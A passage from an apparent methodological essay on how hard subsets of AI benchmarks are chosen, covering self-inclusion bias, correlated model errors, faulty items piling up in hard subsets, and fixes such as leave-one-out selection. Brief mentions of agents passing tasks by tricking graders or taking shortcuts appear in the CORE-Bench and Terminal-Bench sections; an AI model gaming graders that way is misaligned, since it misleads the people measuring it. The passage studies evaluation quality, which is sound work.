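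An average over more models can hide even larger disagreements. On a task about cancelling jobs in Asynq, a system for running jobs in the background, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.6 scored zero on all five runs, while DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which ranks sixth of the seven models overall, averaged 75.6%. On another task, about exporting code from the CirC compiler, all seven models scored between 2.3% and 2.7%. Both tasks could be included in a hard subset, but only the CirC task is hard for all seven models.

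### What a larger panel can't cure

Adding models to a panel reduces self-inclusion and averages out luck. It doesn't remove weaknesses that most of the models share, and recent studies of correlated errors suggest there are many such weaknesses.

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, analyzed the stored answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. This rate was only about 2 percentage points higher for two models from the same company, but it rose 5.5 points with each standard deviation increase in one model's accuracy. The strong models that a team would naturally put on a panel are therefore especially likely to choose the same wrong option when they err.

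Company names also don't always show which models are related. A Google model and one from the company Writer chose the same wrong option on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public connection between the two. A team that balanced its panel by company would treat these two models as independent.

Since the choice of wrong option has no effect on an item mean, the more direct question for hard subsets is how often models fail the same items. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this with nine models from seven families on 1,000 items from MNLI, each with labels from 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. A standard formula converts this into the number of independent models that would carry the same information:

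$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1 + (k-1)\bar{\phi}} = \frac{9}{1 + 8 \times 0.391} = 2.2$$

Here $k$ is the number of models and $\bar{\phi}$ is the average correlation. The result can't exceed $1/\bar{\phi}$, or about 2.6, however many models of this kind a team adds. A panel of 20, as in PRBench, would reach 2.4 at the same correlation.

Some of this correlation is just what a hard subset is meant to capture, since all models will tend to fail items that really are difficult. To check how much, Kohli sorted the items by how far the human annotators disagreed on them, then shuffled each model's errors among items with similar levels of disagreement. The average correlation fell to 0.06. So the models mostly failed together for reasons that human disagreement doesn't account for. (Human disagreement is only a rough measure of difficulty, so the true share due to difficulty may be larger.)

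This affects how to read the stability checks that benchmark teams publish. The Spearman–Brown formula for a panel's reliability can be written in terms of the same correlation:

$$\text{reliability} = \frac{k\bar{\phi}}{1 + (k-1)\bar{\phi}} = \bar{\phi}\, n_{\text{eff}}$$

For Kohli's nine models it comes to 0.85, which looks high even though the panel is equivalent to only about two independent models. Greater similarity between models makes the ordering look more stable while reducing the independent information behind it. The 0.90 reported for FinExam-10K's 17 models implies an average correlation of about 0.35, making the panel equivalent to about 2.6 independent models. These estimates are approximate because the 0.90 is based on ranks and weights the models unequally. The 0.90 is therefore weak evidence about which questions would be hard for a different kind of model.

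Correlations can be even higher in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between their errors, although the models come from three companies.

Models from different families still share errors, so choosing a mix of families helps only partly. In *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) tested how often two models both accept the same false claim, using 15 models with public weights. They read each model's judgment from its internal activations. With one method of reading them, the average error correlation was 0.36 for pairs from the same family and 0.26 for pairs from different families. But the share of false claims that both models accepted was only slightly lower for different-family pairs, at 8.9% compared with 9.8% for same-family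 pairs. With another method, the share was higher for different-family pairs, at 8.9% compared with 8.4%.

The reason is that shared failures also depend on how often each model fails. If two models fail shares $p_1$ and $p_2$ of the items, and their errors have a correlation of $\rho$, then the share that both fail is

$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

If two models each fail 20% of items, they both fail 9.8% of items when the correlation between their failures is 0.36, and 8.2% when it is 0.26. Replacing one model with a model from another family reduces this overlap only slightly, and can increase it if the replacement is less accurate.

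A large panel will usually include at least one model that can answer any given multiple-choice question. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), at least one of 15 models was right on 98.4% of the items, even though models that failed an item chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. On such a test, very few items are hard for every model, and the rest of a hard subset depends on who is on the panel. (With enough models, somebody will also guess correctly.)

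*When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (2026) tested 67 frontier models and found some open-ended mathematics and coding problems that every model failed, but almost no such multiple-choice questions. The format alone could explain this difference. A set of graduate-level science questions had items that every model failed when the models had to write their own answers, but almost none when they could choose from options. The share of items that all the models failed was 2.5 to 8.3 times what the correlations between pairs of models would predict. Items that all 67 models failed will be in the Hard subset whichever of those models a team puts on its panel.

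## Faulty items collect in the hard subset

When every model on a panel fails an item, the item may be faulty. An item is *faulty* if a correct answer can be marked wrong, for example because the answer key has an error, a table is missing, the wording is ambiguous or the grading program is broken. Good models fail these items along with bad ones, so selecting items with low average scores also selects for faulty items.

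### How a small error rate grows

Suppose 3% of a benchmark's 10,000 items are faulty, and the rule for choosing the hard subset selects 90% of the faulty items but only 10% of the sound ones. The hard subset then contains 270 of the 300 faulty items and 970 of the 9,700 sound ones, so 22% of its items are faulty.

Now suppose the developer applies the same rule using scores from better models, and only 1% of the sound items meet it. Better models are still usually marked wrong when the answer key is wrong, so the 270 faulty items stay, along with 97 sound ones. The hard subset is now 74% faulty, although the benchmark has no more errors than before.

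This is Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use here in the form of odds:

$$\frac{P(\text{faulty}\mid\text{Hard})}{P(\text{sound}\mid\text{Hard})} = \frac{P(\text{faulty})}{P(\text{sound})} \times \frac{P(\text{Hard}\mid\text{faulty})}{P(\text{Hard}\mid\text{sound})}$$

The odds start at 3 to 97. Multiplying them by the last ratio gives 27 to 97 with the first panel, where the ratio is 9, and 270 to 97 with the second, where it is 90.

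The example uses a fixed score threshold, so the subset shrinks as the models improve. Making the subset a fixed fraction of the benchmark instead limits the share of its items that can be faulty. If Hard is half of the benchmark, as in PRBench, that share can be at most twice the overall share, or 6% in this example. If Hard is the lowest-scoring tenth, the limit is 30%.

### Missing context in FinExam-10K

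FinExam-10K has enough published counts to check this calculation on real data. After freezing the three difficulty bands, Lin and colleagues drew 30 questions from each and checked by hand whether each question contained everything needed to answer it. They then used these 90 questions to calibrate a labeling procedure for the whole benchmark, and the lead curator rechecked every Hard question by hand.

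| Band | Lacking context, sample of 30 | 95% interval | Lacking context, full check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 3.3% | 0.6–16.7% | 649 of 6,578 (9.9%) |
| Medium | 16.7% | 7.3–33.6% | 859 of 2,183 (39.3%) |
| Hard | 56.7% | 39.2–72.6% | 1,065 of 1,437 (74.1%) |

Many of these questions originally belonged to a group that shared a case description or a table, and splitting the group into separate items dropped the shared material. Lin and colleagues stress that the original questions were not defective. But a model that sees only the shortened version may be unable to work out the answer.

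The full check found more questions with missing context than the sample had suggested, possibly because it used a stricter standard. Its rates for Medium and Hard are above the sample's intervals. Incomplete questions are about equally concentrated in Hard in both. In the full check, 41% of the incomplete questions are in Hard, compared with 5% of the complete ones, a ratio of 8.5, and the ratio in the sample is 8.2.

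Gemini 3.1 Pro has the best score of the 17 models both on Hard as a whole (34.68%) and on its 372 complete questions (54.57%). Only the top three models score higher on the complete questions than on Hard as a whole. GPT-OSS-120B falls from 16.09% on Hard as a whole to 5.65% on the complete questions, so its gap to Gemini 3.1 Pro grows from 19 points to 49. The comparison is slightly uneven, because only the scores on Hard as a whole are free of self-inclusion. A likely reason for the wider gap is that every model is close to guessing when context is missing, which lowers the scores of strong models but raises those of weak models that would otherwise choose a tempting wrong option.

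The missing context also changes what the Hard set appears to measure. Numerical calculations make up 20% of the whole benchmark and 46% of the incomplete Hard questions, but only 6% of the complete Hard questions. A reader who didn't separate the two groups might conclude that the models are bad at calculation, when many of the questions lack the necessary figures. Similarly, Level II of the CFA program supplies 39% of all Hard questions but only about 16% of the complete ones.

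Experts had already reviewed this benchmark twice. They restored missing material when they could recover it from the source, and kept the questions even when they couldn't.

### Tests that reject correct code

In programming benchmarks, the usual fault is a hidden test that requires something the instructions never mention. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of a 500-task benchmark for fixing problems in real software. Three experts had reviewed each task before it entered the set. OpenAI took the 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs and had at least six engineers review each one. Another team rechecked every problem the engineers reported.

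The audit found serious faults in 82 of the 138 tasks (59.4%). One task is to write a tool that reads type hints in Python code. Its hidden tests import a function called `get_annotation`, but that name isn't in the task description, so a working solution that uses any other name fails.

If those 82 tasks were impossible, the highest attainable score on the full benchmark would be 83.6%. The best score at the time was 80.9%, so the real headroom would have been less than 3 points instead of the apparent 19. The limit isn't strict, because GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. In one of them, its reasoning showed that it remembered the software's release notes, which included a parameter the task didn't mention, so a pass doesn't prove that a task is sound.

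OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro as a replacement, then withdrew the recommendation after a second audit, described in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents reviewed the flagged tasks and a researcher made the final decision, judging 200 of them broken. Engineers, with five reviewing each task, found 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark is broken.

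The best models were passing 80.3% of all tasks by then, so if 30% of the tasks were broken, those models must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some faults, such as tests that check only part of the requested change, make a task too easy. They inflate scores and tend to keep a task out of the hard subset, while overly strict tests collect there.

Dan and colleagues repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded another 89 to make SWE-Bench Pro V2. The total of 480, or 66%, is larger than OpenAI's estimate partly because it includes every task whose own files changed. By their classification:

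| Main defect | Tasks | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Grading program or environment | 247 | Can fail correct solutions |
| Unstated requirement | 141 | Can fail correct solutions |
| Instruction contradicts the tests | 15 | Can fail correct solutions |
| Tests check too little | 34 | Makes the task easier |
| Instruction gives away the solution | 22 | Makes the task easier |
| Miscellaneous | 21 | No confirmed defect in most cases |

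In one task, agents had to list the applications installed on a Mac. When an application's name was unreadable, the hidden test required "Sample", but agents that followed the instruction reported "Sample.app". No earlier configuration had solved the task. Once Dan and colleagues stated that ".app" should be removed, all five systems they tried solved it.

They report that after 27 repairs of this kind, all the frontier systems solve at least 15 of the 27 tasks. Every earlier configuration had failed the same 18 of these tasks, so those 18 would have looked like the hardest in the benchmark.

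The Hard split shows the same concentration. Dan and colleagues edited 39 of its instructions (76%) after selection, while their counts imply that they edited at most 128 of the other 591 (22%). Reviewers may have looked more closely at the Hard tasks, and not every edit fixed a fault. Still, most of the model failures that put these tasks in the split were on instructions that have since changed.

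### Questions on which people disagree

Some items have no clear error but no clear answer either. Phang and colleagues measured this in MNLI and SNLI, where five people had labeled each test item. Items stayed in the datasets if at least three of the five agreed, and the majority label became the answer key. The stronger the model used for filtering, the less the annotators had agreed on the items that remained. The items removed in the first round had high agreement whichever model was used.

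A majority vote of five annotators is a weak basis for an answer key when opinion is divided. If 60% of people would choose one label and 40% another, five random annotators would choose the less popular label by majority 32% of the time. With a 90–10 split, this would happen less than 1% of the time. Selecting items with low agreement therefore also selects items whose key might have been different with five other annotators.

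Phang and colleagues could not determine whether the surviving items were difficult, ambiguous or mislabeled. They suggest collecting more labels for such items and scoring models on how well they predict the spread of human answers. If people split 60/40 between two labels, a model would then score well by assigning those labels probabilities of 60% and 40%.

Poor writing has a similar effect. *BenchMarker* (2026) checks multiple-choice questions for flaws and uses item response theory to estimate how difficult they are for models. In all three datasets it compares, questions with two or more writing flaws are harder on average than the rest. The difference is largest in AQUA, a set of algebra problems, where these questions have an average difficulty of 0.24, compared with −0.25 for the rest.

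### Faults that only strong models reveal

Weak models fail sound and faulty items alike, so their failures provide little evidence of faults. For these models, the last ratio in Bayes' rule is close to 1. It grows as models start to solve the sound items.

*Life After Benchmark Saturation*, by Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), follows this process in CORE-Bench Hard, a set of 45 tasks in which an agent has to rerun the code behind a scientific paper and report particular results. The tasks are called "Hard" because the agent gets fewer instructions, not because models failed them. Early agents often got stuck installing compatible versions of the software before they reached the faults. Later agents got further, and when Nadgir and colleagues read the logs, they found errors in 15 tasks and shortcuts to the answer in 20, with four tasks in both groups.

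In one task, the question asked for the highest value on an axis, but the answer key gave the lowest. In another, the code's answer varied between runs, although it had been the same in three runs during construction. Nadgir and colleagues noticed the variation only after several agents had been marked as failing the task without making any visible mistake.

Benchmark errors can account for nearly all of a model's apparent failures in a hard subset. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had faculty members and graduate researchers review questions in their own subfields. For three benchmarks based on existing exercises and exams, they reviewed only questions on which every attempt by GPT-5.6-Sol had been marked wrong, in effect a hard subset based on one model's results. Of the 152 cases, 148 were errors in the question, the reference answer or the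 grading, and only four were the model's mistakes.

In one case the model gave the tension in a rope as $P/(3\sqrt{6})$, and the reference answer was $\sqrt{6}P/18$. The two are equal, but the grading program compared how the expressions were written and gave the model zero.

### Sound items that every model fails

It would be a mistake to conclude that any item no model can solve should go. Lue Chee Lip, Moraski and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes a Terminal-Bench Task Hard?*, examined 125 tasks that no agent had solved honestly. The tasks come from the development of Terminal-Bench 3, in which agents work at a computer's command line. For each task, they asked four questions in order:

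1. Does the author's own solution fail?
2. Did technical breakdowns cause at least half of the agents' failures?
3. Is there firm evidence that an agent can pass by tricking the grader?
4. If none of these applies, is there at least one recorded run of the author's solution, and did every such run pass?

The first three questions ruled out 14, 8 and 4 tasks, respectively. Another 78 met the fourth condition, and the remaining 21 had too little evidence either way. Agents scored 0% on one of the 78 after 33 attempts, typically producing about 275,000 tokens of output per attempt. They also scored 0% on one of the excluded tasks, but all 18 attempts at it broke down before the agent did any real work.

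MMGist's source benchmarks contain 695 items that all 12 panel models failed, and Yuan and colleagues confirmed faults in 27.8% of them. Dropping all 695 would have removed about 500 items with no confirmed fault. Their pipeline kept 96% of ZeroBench, a set of visual puzzles designed to be too hard for current models.

The share of faulty items varies enormously between audits:

| Items reviewed | Number | Found faulty | Share |
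|---|---|---|---|
| Three physics benchmarks: GPT-5.6-Sol failed every attempt | 152 | 148 | 97% |
| FinExam-10K: all 17 models failed | 188 | 141 | 75% |
| SWE-bench Verified: o3 did not solve consistently | 138 | 82 | 59% |
| MMGist's source pool: all 12 models failed | 695 | 193 | 28% |
| Terminal-Bench 3: no honest pass | 125 | 26, plus 21 unresolved | 21% |

The audits used different definitions and standards, but by Bayes' rule, the range may also reflect how many sound items models fail. Frontier models can solve nearly all the sound physics exercises, so nearly all their remaining failures are on faulty ones. Terminal-Bench 3 is designed to include tasks that current agents fail, so agents fail many sound tasks too. Developers therefore can't apply one benchmark's fault rate to another.

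Dropping every item that the whole panel fails would also remove much of the headroom. Every remaining item would already have been solved by at least one model, and the benchmark would lose the sound items that could reveal a new ability.

### Telling the two apart

To keep an unsolved item, a developer needs evidence from outside the panel that a correct answer exists and that the grader accepts it. For programming tasks, the basic check is to run the author's solution, which should pass, and an empty one, which should fail. This catches a broken grader but not an unstated requirement, because the author's solution already meets the requirement. In the Mac task, for example, the author's solution removed ".app", as the test expected.

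Dan and colleagues therefore tested their instruction repairs blind. A second engineer, who had seen neither the original task nor the reference solution, wrote a solution from the edited instruction alone. They accepted a repair only if that solution passed the hidden tests. The equivalent for an exam question is to have an expert answer it without seeing the answer key.

Having people check every item this way is too expensive, so most teams use models to choose which items people should check. For example, if weak models answer a question correctly and strong ones don't, the answer key may be wrong. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) ranks suspect items statistically and finds that the flags are more reliable near the top of the list. Many lower-ranked items have no single best answer. Newer benchmarks had inherited some of the errors it found from the older ones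 they were built from. Comparing strong and weak models doesn't help when all of them fail.

A strong model can also read the item and the failed attempts. Dan and colleagues had a model judge whether the agent or the task caused each failure. This found 39 suspect tasks that comparing the instructions with the tests had missed. Engineers then checked every flag from both audits and rejected those on 45 of the 200 flagged tasks. In OpenAI's audit of SWE-Bench Pro, the models reported fewer broken tasks than the engineers did.

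The judges may make the same mistakes as the panel. On 41 of the FinExam-10K questions that all 17 models failed, every model chose the same wrong option. A judge that also picks this option could report that the key is wrong, and the benchmark would lose a sound question because it is hard. If the key really is wrong but matches a common mistake, the judge may not flag it.

MMGist's review is open to this risk. Its five judges come from the same five companies as the 12 panel models. They see the panel's answers, and in a second round they see one another's verdicts before voting again. People then review only the items that at least three judges consider faulty. This protects sound items from a mistaken verdict, but a fault the judges miss stays in the benchmark. Yuan and colleagues acknowledge that the judges may share blind spots.

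Agreement between judges is therefore not enough. Lue Chee Lip and colleagues used a panel of judges on 53 disputed runs. The panel was unanimous on 48, but its majority verdict matched the human label on only 41 of the 53. So at least seven unanimous verdicts contradicted the human label, even if all five divided verdicts did too.

Reviewing only the failures introduces its own bias, because reviewers can find faults that lowered a score but not those that raised it. On the physics part of Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-written questions, Ansari and colleagues again reviewed only questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt. Their corrected set keeps 116 of the 202 questions, and the model's score rises from 47.3% to 78.7%. Removing any 86 questions on which the model scored zero would by itself raise its score from 47.3% to 82.3%.

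This is self-inclusion in reverse, since one model's failures determine which questions reviewers may remove. GPT-5.6-Sol gained 31 points, compared with 29 for Claude Fable 5 and 24 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The removed questions may all have been faulty, but reviewers didn't check the other two models' failures in the same way. FinExam-10K's first audit avoided this problem by sampling 30 questions from every band, including questions that most models got right.

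## Ways to keep a model from defining its own test

A benchmark team can break the circularity in several ways. It can leave out a model's own answers when choosing the items used to test that model, or choose items using one run and score another. It can also choose items using one group of models and report scores for a different group, or measure difficulty by something other than model scores.

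### Leave-one-out subsets

The most direct correction is a *leave-one-out subset*, a hard subset chosen for each model using only the other models' scores. Lin and colleagues use it for FinExam-10K. To score a model on Hard, they recompute each question's group-balanced mean from the other 16 models and apply the same cut-off of one third. They can do this from the existing score matrix without any new runs.

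A small invented case shows what changes. Four new models answer six items, and an item is Hard if its mean is one third or lower:

| | A | B | C | D | Mean, all four | Without A | Without B | Without C | Without D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Item 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.00 |
| Item 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
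| Item 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.67 | 0.33 |
| Item 5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.00 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Item 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.00 |

The full panel puts items 5 and 6 in Hard. The leave-one-out subsets have three items each, and every model scores higher:

| Model | Score on the shared set (items 5 and 6) | Leave-one-out items | Score on them |
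|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/2 | 3, 5, 6 | 2/3 |
| B | 0 | 4, 5, 6 | 1/3 |
| C | 0 | 3, 5, 6 | 1/3 |
| D | 1/2 | 4, 5, 6 | 2/3 |

The average score doubles from 0.25 to 0.50 when self-inclusion is removed, but part of the rise comes from slightly easier items qualifying. The cutoff, a mean of one third or lower, allows one pass in four with four models and one pass in three with three models.

Comparing panels of equal size separates the effect of shrinking the panel from the effect of leaving out the model's own answers. Model A belongs to three possible three-model panels (ABC, ABD and ACD), and it averages 0.44 on the subsets those panels produce. The same calculation for B, C and D brings the average across all four models to 0.28. About 3 of the 25 points therefore come from shrinking the panel, and the other 22 come from leaving out the model's own answers.

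*DistressBench* (2026), which tests how well models support people in a crisis, has a similar problem because some of the models it tests come from the same developers as its three AI judges. It rescores those models without the related judge. But removing a lenient judge lowers any model's score more than removing a strict one, so *DistressBench* also measures the effect of each removal on 14 models unrelated to any judge and uses that as a baseline. A team with a hard subset could do the same with models outside the panel used to choose it. If removing model A from that panel raises the outside models' scores, that gain comes from the change of panel, and only A's gain beyond it is a sign of self-inclusion.

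When items are scored as right or wrong, a leave-one-out subset can't lower a model's score, for the same reason as in Li's proof about replacing a panel member. The rise therefore doesn't prove that there was much bad luck to correct.

Another drawback is that the models are no longer scored on the same items. A and D each score 2/3 on their own items, but each would score 1/3 on the other's. To compare two models fairly, a team can select items using only the other models' scores, then score both models on those items. The scores of B and C alone select items 5 and 6, on which A and D each score 1/2. With 20 models there are 190 pairs, but the team can compute every comparison from the answers it already has.

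### Leave-one-out scores in FinExam-10K

Only some of the published FinExam-10K results are leave-one-out. These include the full-benchmark scores by difficulty band, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro's 34.68% on Hard. The abstract attributes that score to the frozen Hard band, but no whole number of correct answers out of 1,437 gives 34.68% (498 would give 34.66% and 499 would give 34.73%). The counts of questions in each band and the scores on the 372 complete Hard questions, including Gemini's 54.57%, use the frozen bands. In those 372-question scores, a model's own results still helped decide which questions counted as Hard.

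Lin and colleagues don't report both versions for the same model, so the size of the correction has to be estimated. With the reported reliability of 0.90 and 14% of the items in Hard, the earlier formula suggests that self-inclusion lowers a typical panel model's score by about 4 points.

The published scores also indicate that the bands shift with the strength of the model left out. Weighting Gemini's three band scores by the frozen band sizes gives an overall accuracy of 85.6%, but its actual accuracy is 85.3%, so its own bands must contain fewer Easy questions or more Hard ones. This is because the panel is weaker without Gemini, and more questions fall below the cut-off. For Fin-R1-7B, the weakest model, the same calculation gives 50.3% against an actual 51.5%, so its bands must contain more Easy questions or fewer Hard ones. A fixed threshold thus gives strong models a slightly easier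 Hard set than it gives weak ones. A quota, such as the lowest-scoring half in PRBench, would at least keep the number of items constant.

Leaving a model out of the panel that selects its questions does not remove related models. When Lin and colleagues score GPT-5.6-Sol, six other OpenAI models remain on the panel and carry about 37% of the weight. Any weakness they share with GPT-5.6-Sol still affects which questions it is tested on.

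An extension is to leave out every model from the same developer as the model being tested. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) did this for 1,000 MMLU-Pro questions and 122 models from 17 developers. The resulting difficulty estimates correlated at 0.9988 with those from all 122 models. A high correlation was to be expected, because developers in that collection average only about seven models each and most of the panel stayed the same each time. In FinExam-10K, leaving out OpenAI would remove seven of the 17 models.

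When item difficulty is estimated from a small panel, removing even one model can change the estimates. *Your Benchmark Is an Empirical Measure Over Difficulty* (2026) estimated difficulties from 12 models, then removed each model in turn, and the rank correlation with the original estimates fell as low as 0.91. When Wang and colleagues did the same with their nine reference models, the typical item's difficulty shifted by 0.08 to 0.12 units on the Rasch scale. That was about three times the shift in simulations where the data fit the Rasch model exactly, so random variation in the answers explains only part of it. Wang and colleagues don't identify the cause, but models with different strengths would produce this pattern.

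### Choosing on one run and scoring another

A team can instead run the panel of models twice, using the first set of answers to choose the Hard items and the second to score the models. Every model then takes the same test, unlike with leave-one-out subsets.

To see what this removes, split a model's own deviation on an item into a lasting part, with variance $\sigma_w^2$, and luck that changes from run to run, with variance $\sigma_u^2$. In the notation used earlier, the loss from self-inclusion is

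$$\underbrace{L\,\frac{(\sigma_w^2 + \sigma_u^2)/M}{\mathrm{SD}(s)}}_{\text{same run}} \qquad\text{or}\qquad \underbrace{L\,\frac{\sigma_w^2/M}{\mathrm{SD}(s)}}_{\text{fresh run}}.$$

Only the effect of luck disappears. Luck caused the three-point rise that Xu and colleagues found for Qwen3-8B, while lasting weaknesses accounted for about a third of the loss that Li measured on BigCodeBench.

The more consistently a model fails the same tasks, the less a fresh run changes. In *CUA-SPEEDRUN*, Aggarwal, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran GPT-6 Astra five times on 50 tasks in which an agent operates a desktop computer. The model got full credit on 42 tasks in every run, on two tasks in four of the five runs, and on six tasks in none. It therefore missed full credit on an average of 6.4 tasks per run. If a team collected the failures from one run and tried them again, the model would get full credit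 on only about 6% of them on average, so a fresh run would leave nearly all of them in the subset.

The extra work is modest because only the selected items need a second run. That would add 14% to the number of answers in FinExam-10K and 50% in PRBench. But the answers from the two runs have to be independent. Many teams turn off random sampling so that a model gives the same answer each time. A second run under those settings mostly repeats the first, including any luck in it.

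One way is to select tasks using old runs and test the selection only on later ones. *Trajectory-Aware Benchmark Subset Selection for Cost-Efficient Software Engineering Agent Regression Testing* (2026) does this for programming tasks. When the data comes from several models, it orders the runs by submission date, so the later runs can also come from models not used in the selection.

### Choosing with some models and reporting others

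The next step is to separate the models completely, so that one group chooses the items and the benchmark reports only other models. No reported score then contains self-inclusion. Models released after PRBench meet this condition automatically on its Hard sets, since they had no part in choosing the items. However, items that were hard for older models may not be hard for newer ones, as the small drops on MedPRMBench suggested.

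*Agentic4PDM* (2026) keeps the model being tested out of the choice of samples. It tests an agent that diagnoses industrial faults, using samples that a large share of a fixed set of other models got wrong. It takes nearly equal numbers from each class of fault and leaves out samples that every model got wrong, in case their labels are bad. The paper also warns that one recurring pattern of difficulty may dominate the chosen samples. Using separate models to choose the samples doesn't prevent this, because the samples still reflect those models' weaknesses.

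Aggarwal and colleagues use held-out models to check a subset. They wanted a smaller version of OSWorld, a set of 295 desktop tasks, and had full results for nine model configurations. They removed one configuration, chose a subset using the other eight, and compared the removed configuration's score on the subset with its score on all 295 tasks. They repeated this for each configuration and settled on 50 tasks. Their subset is meant to be representative rather than hard, but the same method would work for a hard one.

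The held-out scores were off by an average of 2.16 points with 50 tasks, but by 4.36 points with 49 and 4.21 with 51, so some of the apparent precision at exactly 50 is probably luck. Random selection balanced for difficulty was off by 4.02 points with 50 tasks.

Aggarwal and colleagues chose the final subset again using all nine panel configurations, so the scores of those nine on it aren't held out. They report results for 56 configurations, and at least 47 of these weren't used to choose the subset, including those of GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5. Some of the 47, such as GPT-5.6 Luna, are panel models with a different reasoning setting, so they aren't really independent of the panel.

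An experiment by Aggarwal and colleagues shows how a held-out test can stop working. They asked an AI coding agent to find better ways of choosing 32 tasks from OSWorld 2.0. The agent had results from six models and could see how well each method predicted the results of a model left out of those six. Over 34 candidate methods, this validation error fell from 2.43 points to 0.01, but the error on a seventh model, which the researchers had kept back, went from 3.90 points to 4.00. The agent had revised its methods in response to the six models' results, so those models had effectively become part of the selection panel. A benchmark team that tries several rules and keeps the one with the best leave-one-out results faces the same risk, and needs at least one model whose results it doesn't look at until the end.

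### Difficulty measured on people

Benchmark designers can also define difficulty by how hard people find each item, without using model scores. A drop in model scores on the hard items is then informative, because models might do just as well on those items as on the rest.

Expert ratings of difficulty take the least extra work. The professionals who wrote and reviewed the PRBench questions could have rated each one at the same time. But experts may misjudge what other people find hard.

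Measured difficulty is better where it exists. *What Makes Medical Examination Items Difficult?* (2026) tests how well language models can judge the difficulty of 201 items from the US medical licensing examination and 158 from the certification examination for physician assistants. Each item has an empirical difficulty value, and the paper sorts the items into five bands, with cut-offs at every 20th percentile of a separate set of items. A benchmark could use the hardest band as its Hard set, and adding another AI model to the leaderboard would then not change which items are in it.

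Data on human answers are expensive to collect from scratch, because a stable estimate takes hundreds of answers per question. They also depend on who took the test, since a question that is hard for students may be routine for a specialist. Lin and colleagues plan to add evidence from human answers to later versions of FinExam-10K where it is available.

When tasks are long, few people can attempt each one, so completion time is a more practical measure of difficulty than success rate. METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, has measured difficulty by the time skilled people need for a task. However, a long completion time doesn't always mean a task is difficult, since some tasks take hours only because they involve a lot of routine work.

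Using human results to select hard questions doesn't remove faulty ones either. If the answer key is wrong, both people and models lose marks for correct answers, so the question looks hard for both. But when strong candidates consistently choose the same "wrong" option, the key may be at fault.

### Items made hard on purpose

A team can also write or alter items to be difficult without first checking which ones models fail. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) used both this method and a conventional hard subset in *Conditional Accuracy Profiles*, so the two can be compared.

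Li and colleagues' benchmark tests models as judges. A judge sees a question with two answers, one correct and one containing a planted error, and has to pick the better one. Seven models judged 2,092 such pairs, and the first hard subset consists of the 245 pairs that at least one of them got wrong. Li and colleagues call the resulting problem a "circular dependency." To avoid it, they built a second subset of 139 pairs without using any judge's errors. For these pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro added a minor flaw to the correct answer and one or two true statements to the incorrect one.

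The scores in the first column are calculated from the published results for each type of error:

| Judge | 245 pairs chosen from errors | 139 constructed pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 86% | 76% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 81% | 70% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74% | 71% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 73% | 72% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 62% | 68% |
| GPT-4o | 49% | 60% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 29% | 51% |

(Li and colleagues give slightly different overall figures for the first subset, 89.7% for Sonnet and 80.5% for Haiku, apparently because they include reworded and lengthened versions of the answers.)

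The judges' scores span 57 points on the first subset and 25 on the second. Part of the difference comes from the mix of errors, since invented facts make up 62% of the first subset and 28% of the second. But the pattern also holds for invented facts alone. Five of the judges do worse on the constructed pairs, while GPT-4o-mini's score more than doubles, from 12.5% to 26.9%. A rule that keeps every item at least one judge got wrong mostly selects items the weakest judges got wrong, so it lowers their scores the most. The same effect lowered Llama-3.3-70B's score on OpenTWBench.

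Some wrong answers leave out an essential condition, and Sonnet was 11 points worse than Haiku at spotting these in the first subset, which was chosen from errors. That gap disappeared on the constructed pairs in the second subset, where Sonnet scored 36.7% and Haiku 33.3%. But the second subset has only 30 pairs of this type, and each score could be off by about 15 points, so it is too small to confirm or refute the gap. The gap was also present before any selection by score, which suggests it was not an artifact of selection. On all 523 such pairs in the full benchmark, Sonnet scored 86% and Haiku 93%.

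Constructing hard items makes the test depend on whoever writes them instead of on the panel. GPT-4o wrote the original wrong answers. When Li and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write new ones for 200 of the questions, all seven judges did worse on every type of error. Including a check for consistency when the answers switch places, the average drop was 17.8 points and the largest was 40, although an automatic rating found the two sets of errors about equally subtle. The judges' ranking stayed mostly the same, except on omitted conditions, where the rank correlation was only 0.25. Gemini 2.5 Pro altered the 139 pairs and was also one of the seven judges. It came third, so it had no obvious advantage, but using a generator that wasn't being tested would have avoided this concern.

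Making items harder can also introduce faults. Adding a flaw to the correct answer may make it debatable which answer in the pair is better. Gemini succeeded on only 139 of about 288 attempts, which suggests that these edits are hard to automate.

### Adding human review to a model filter

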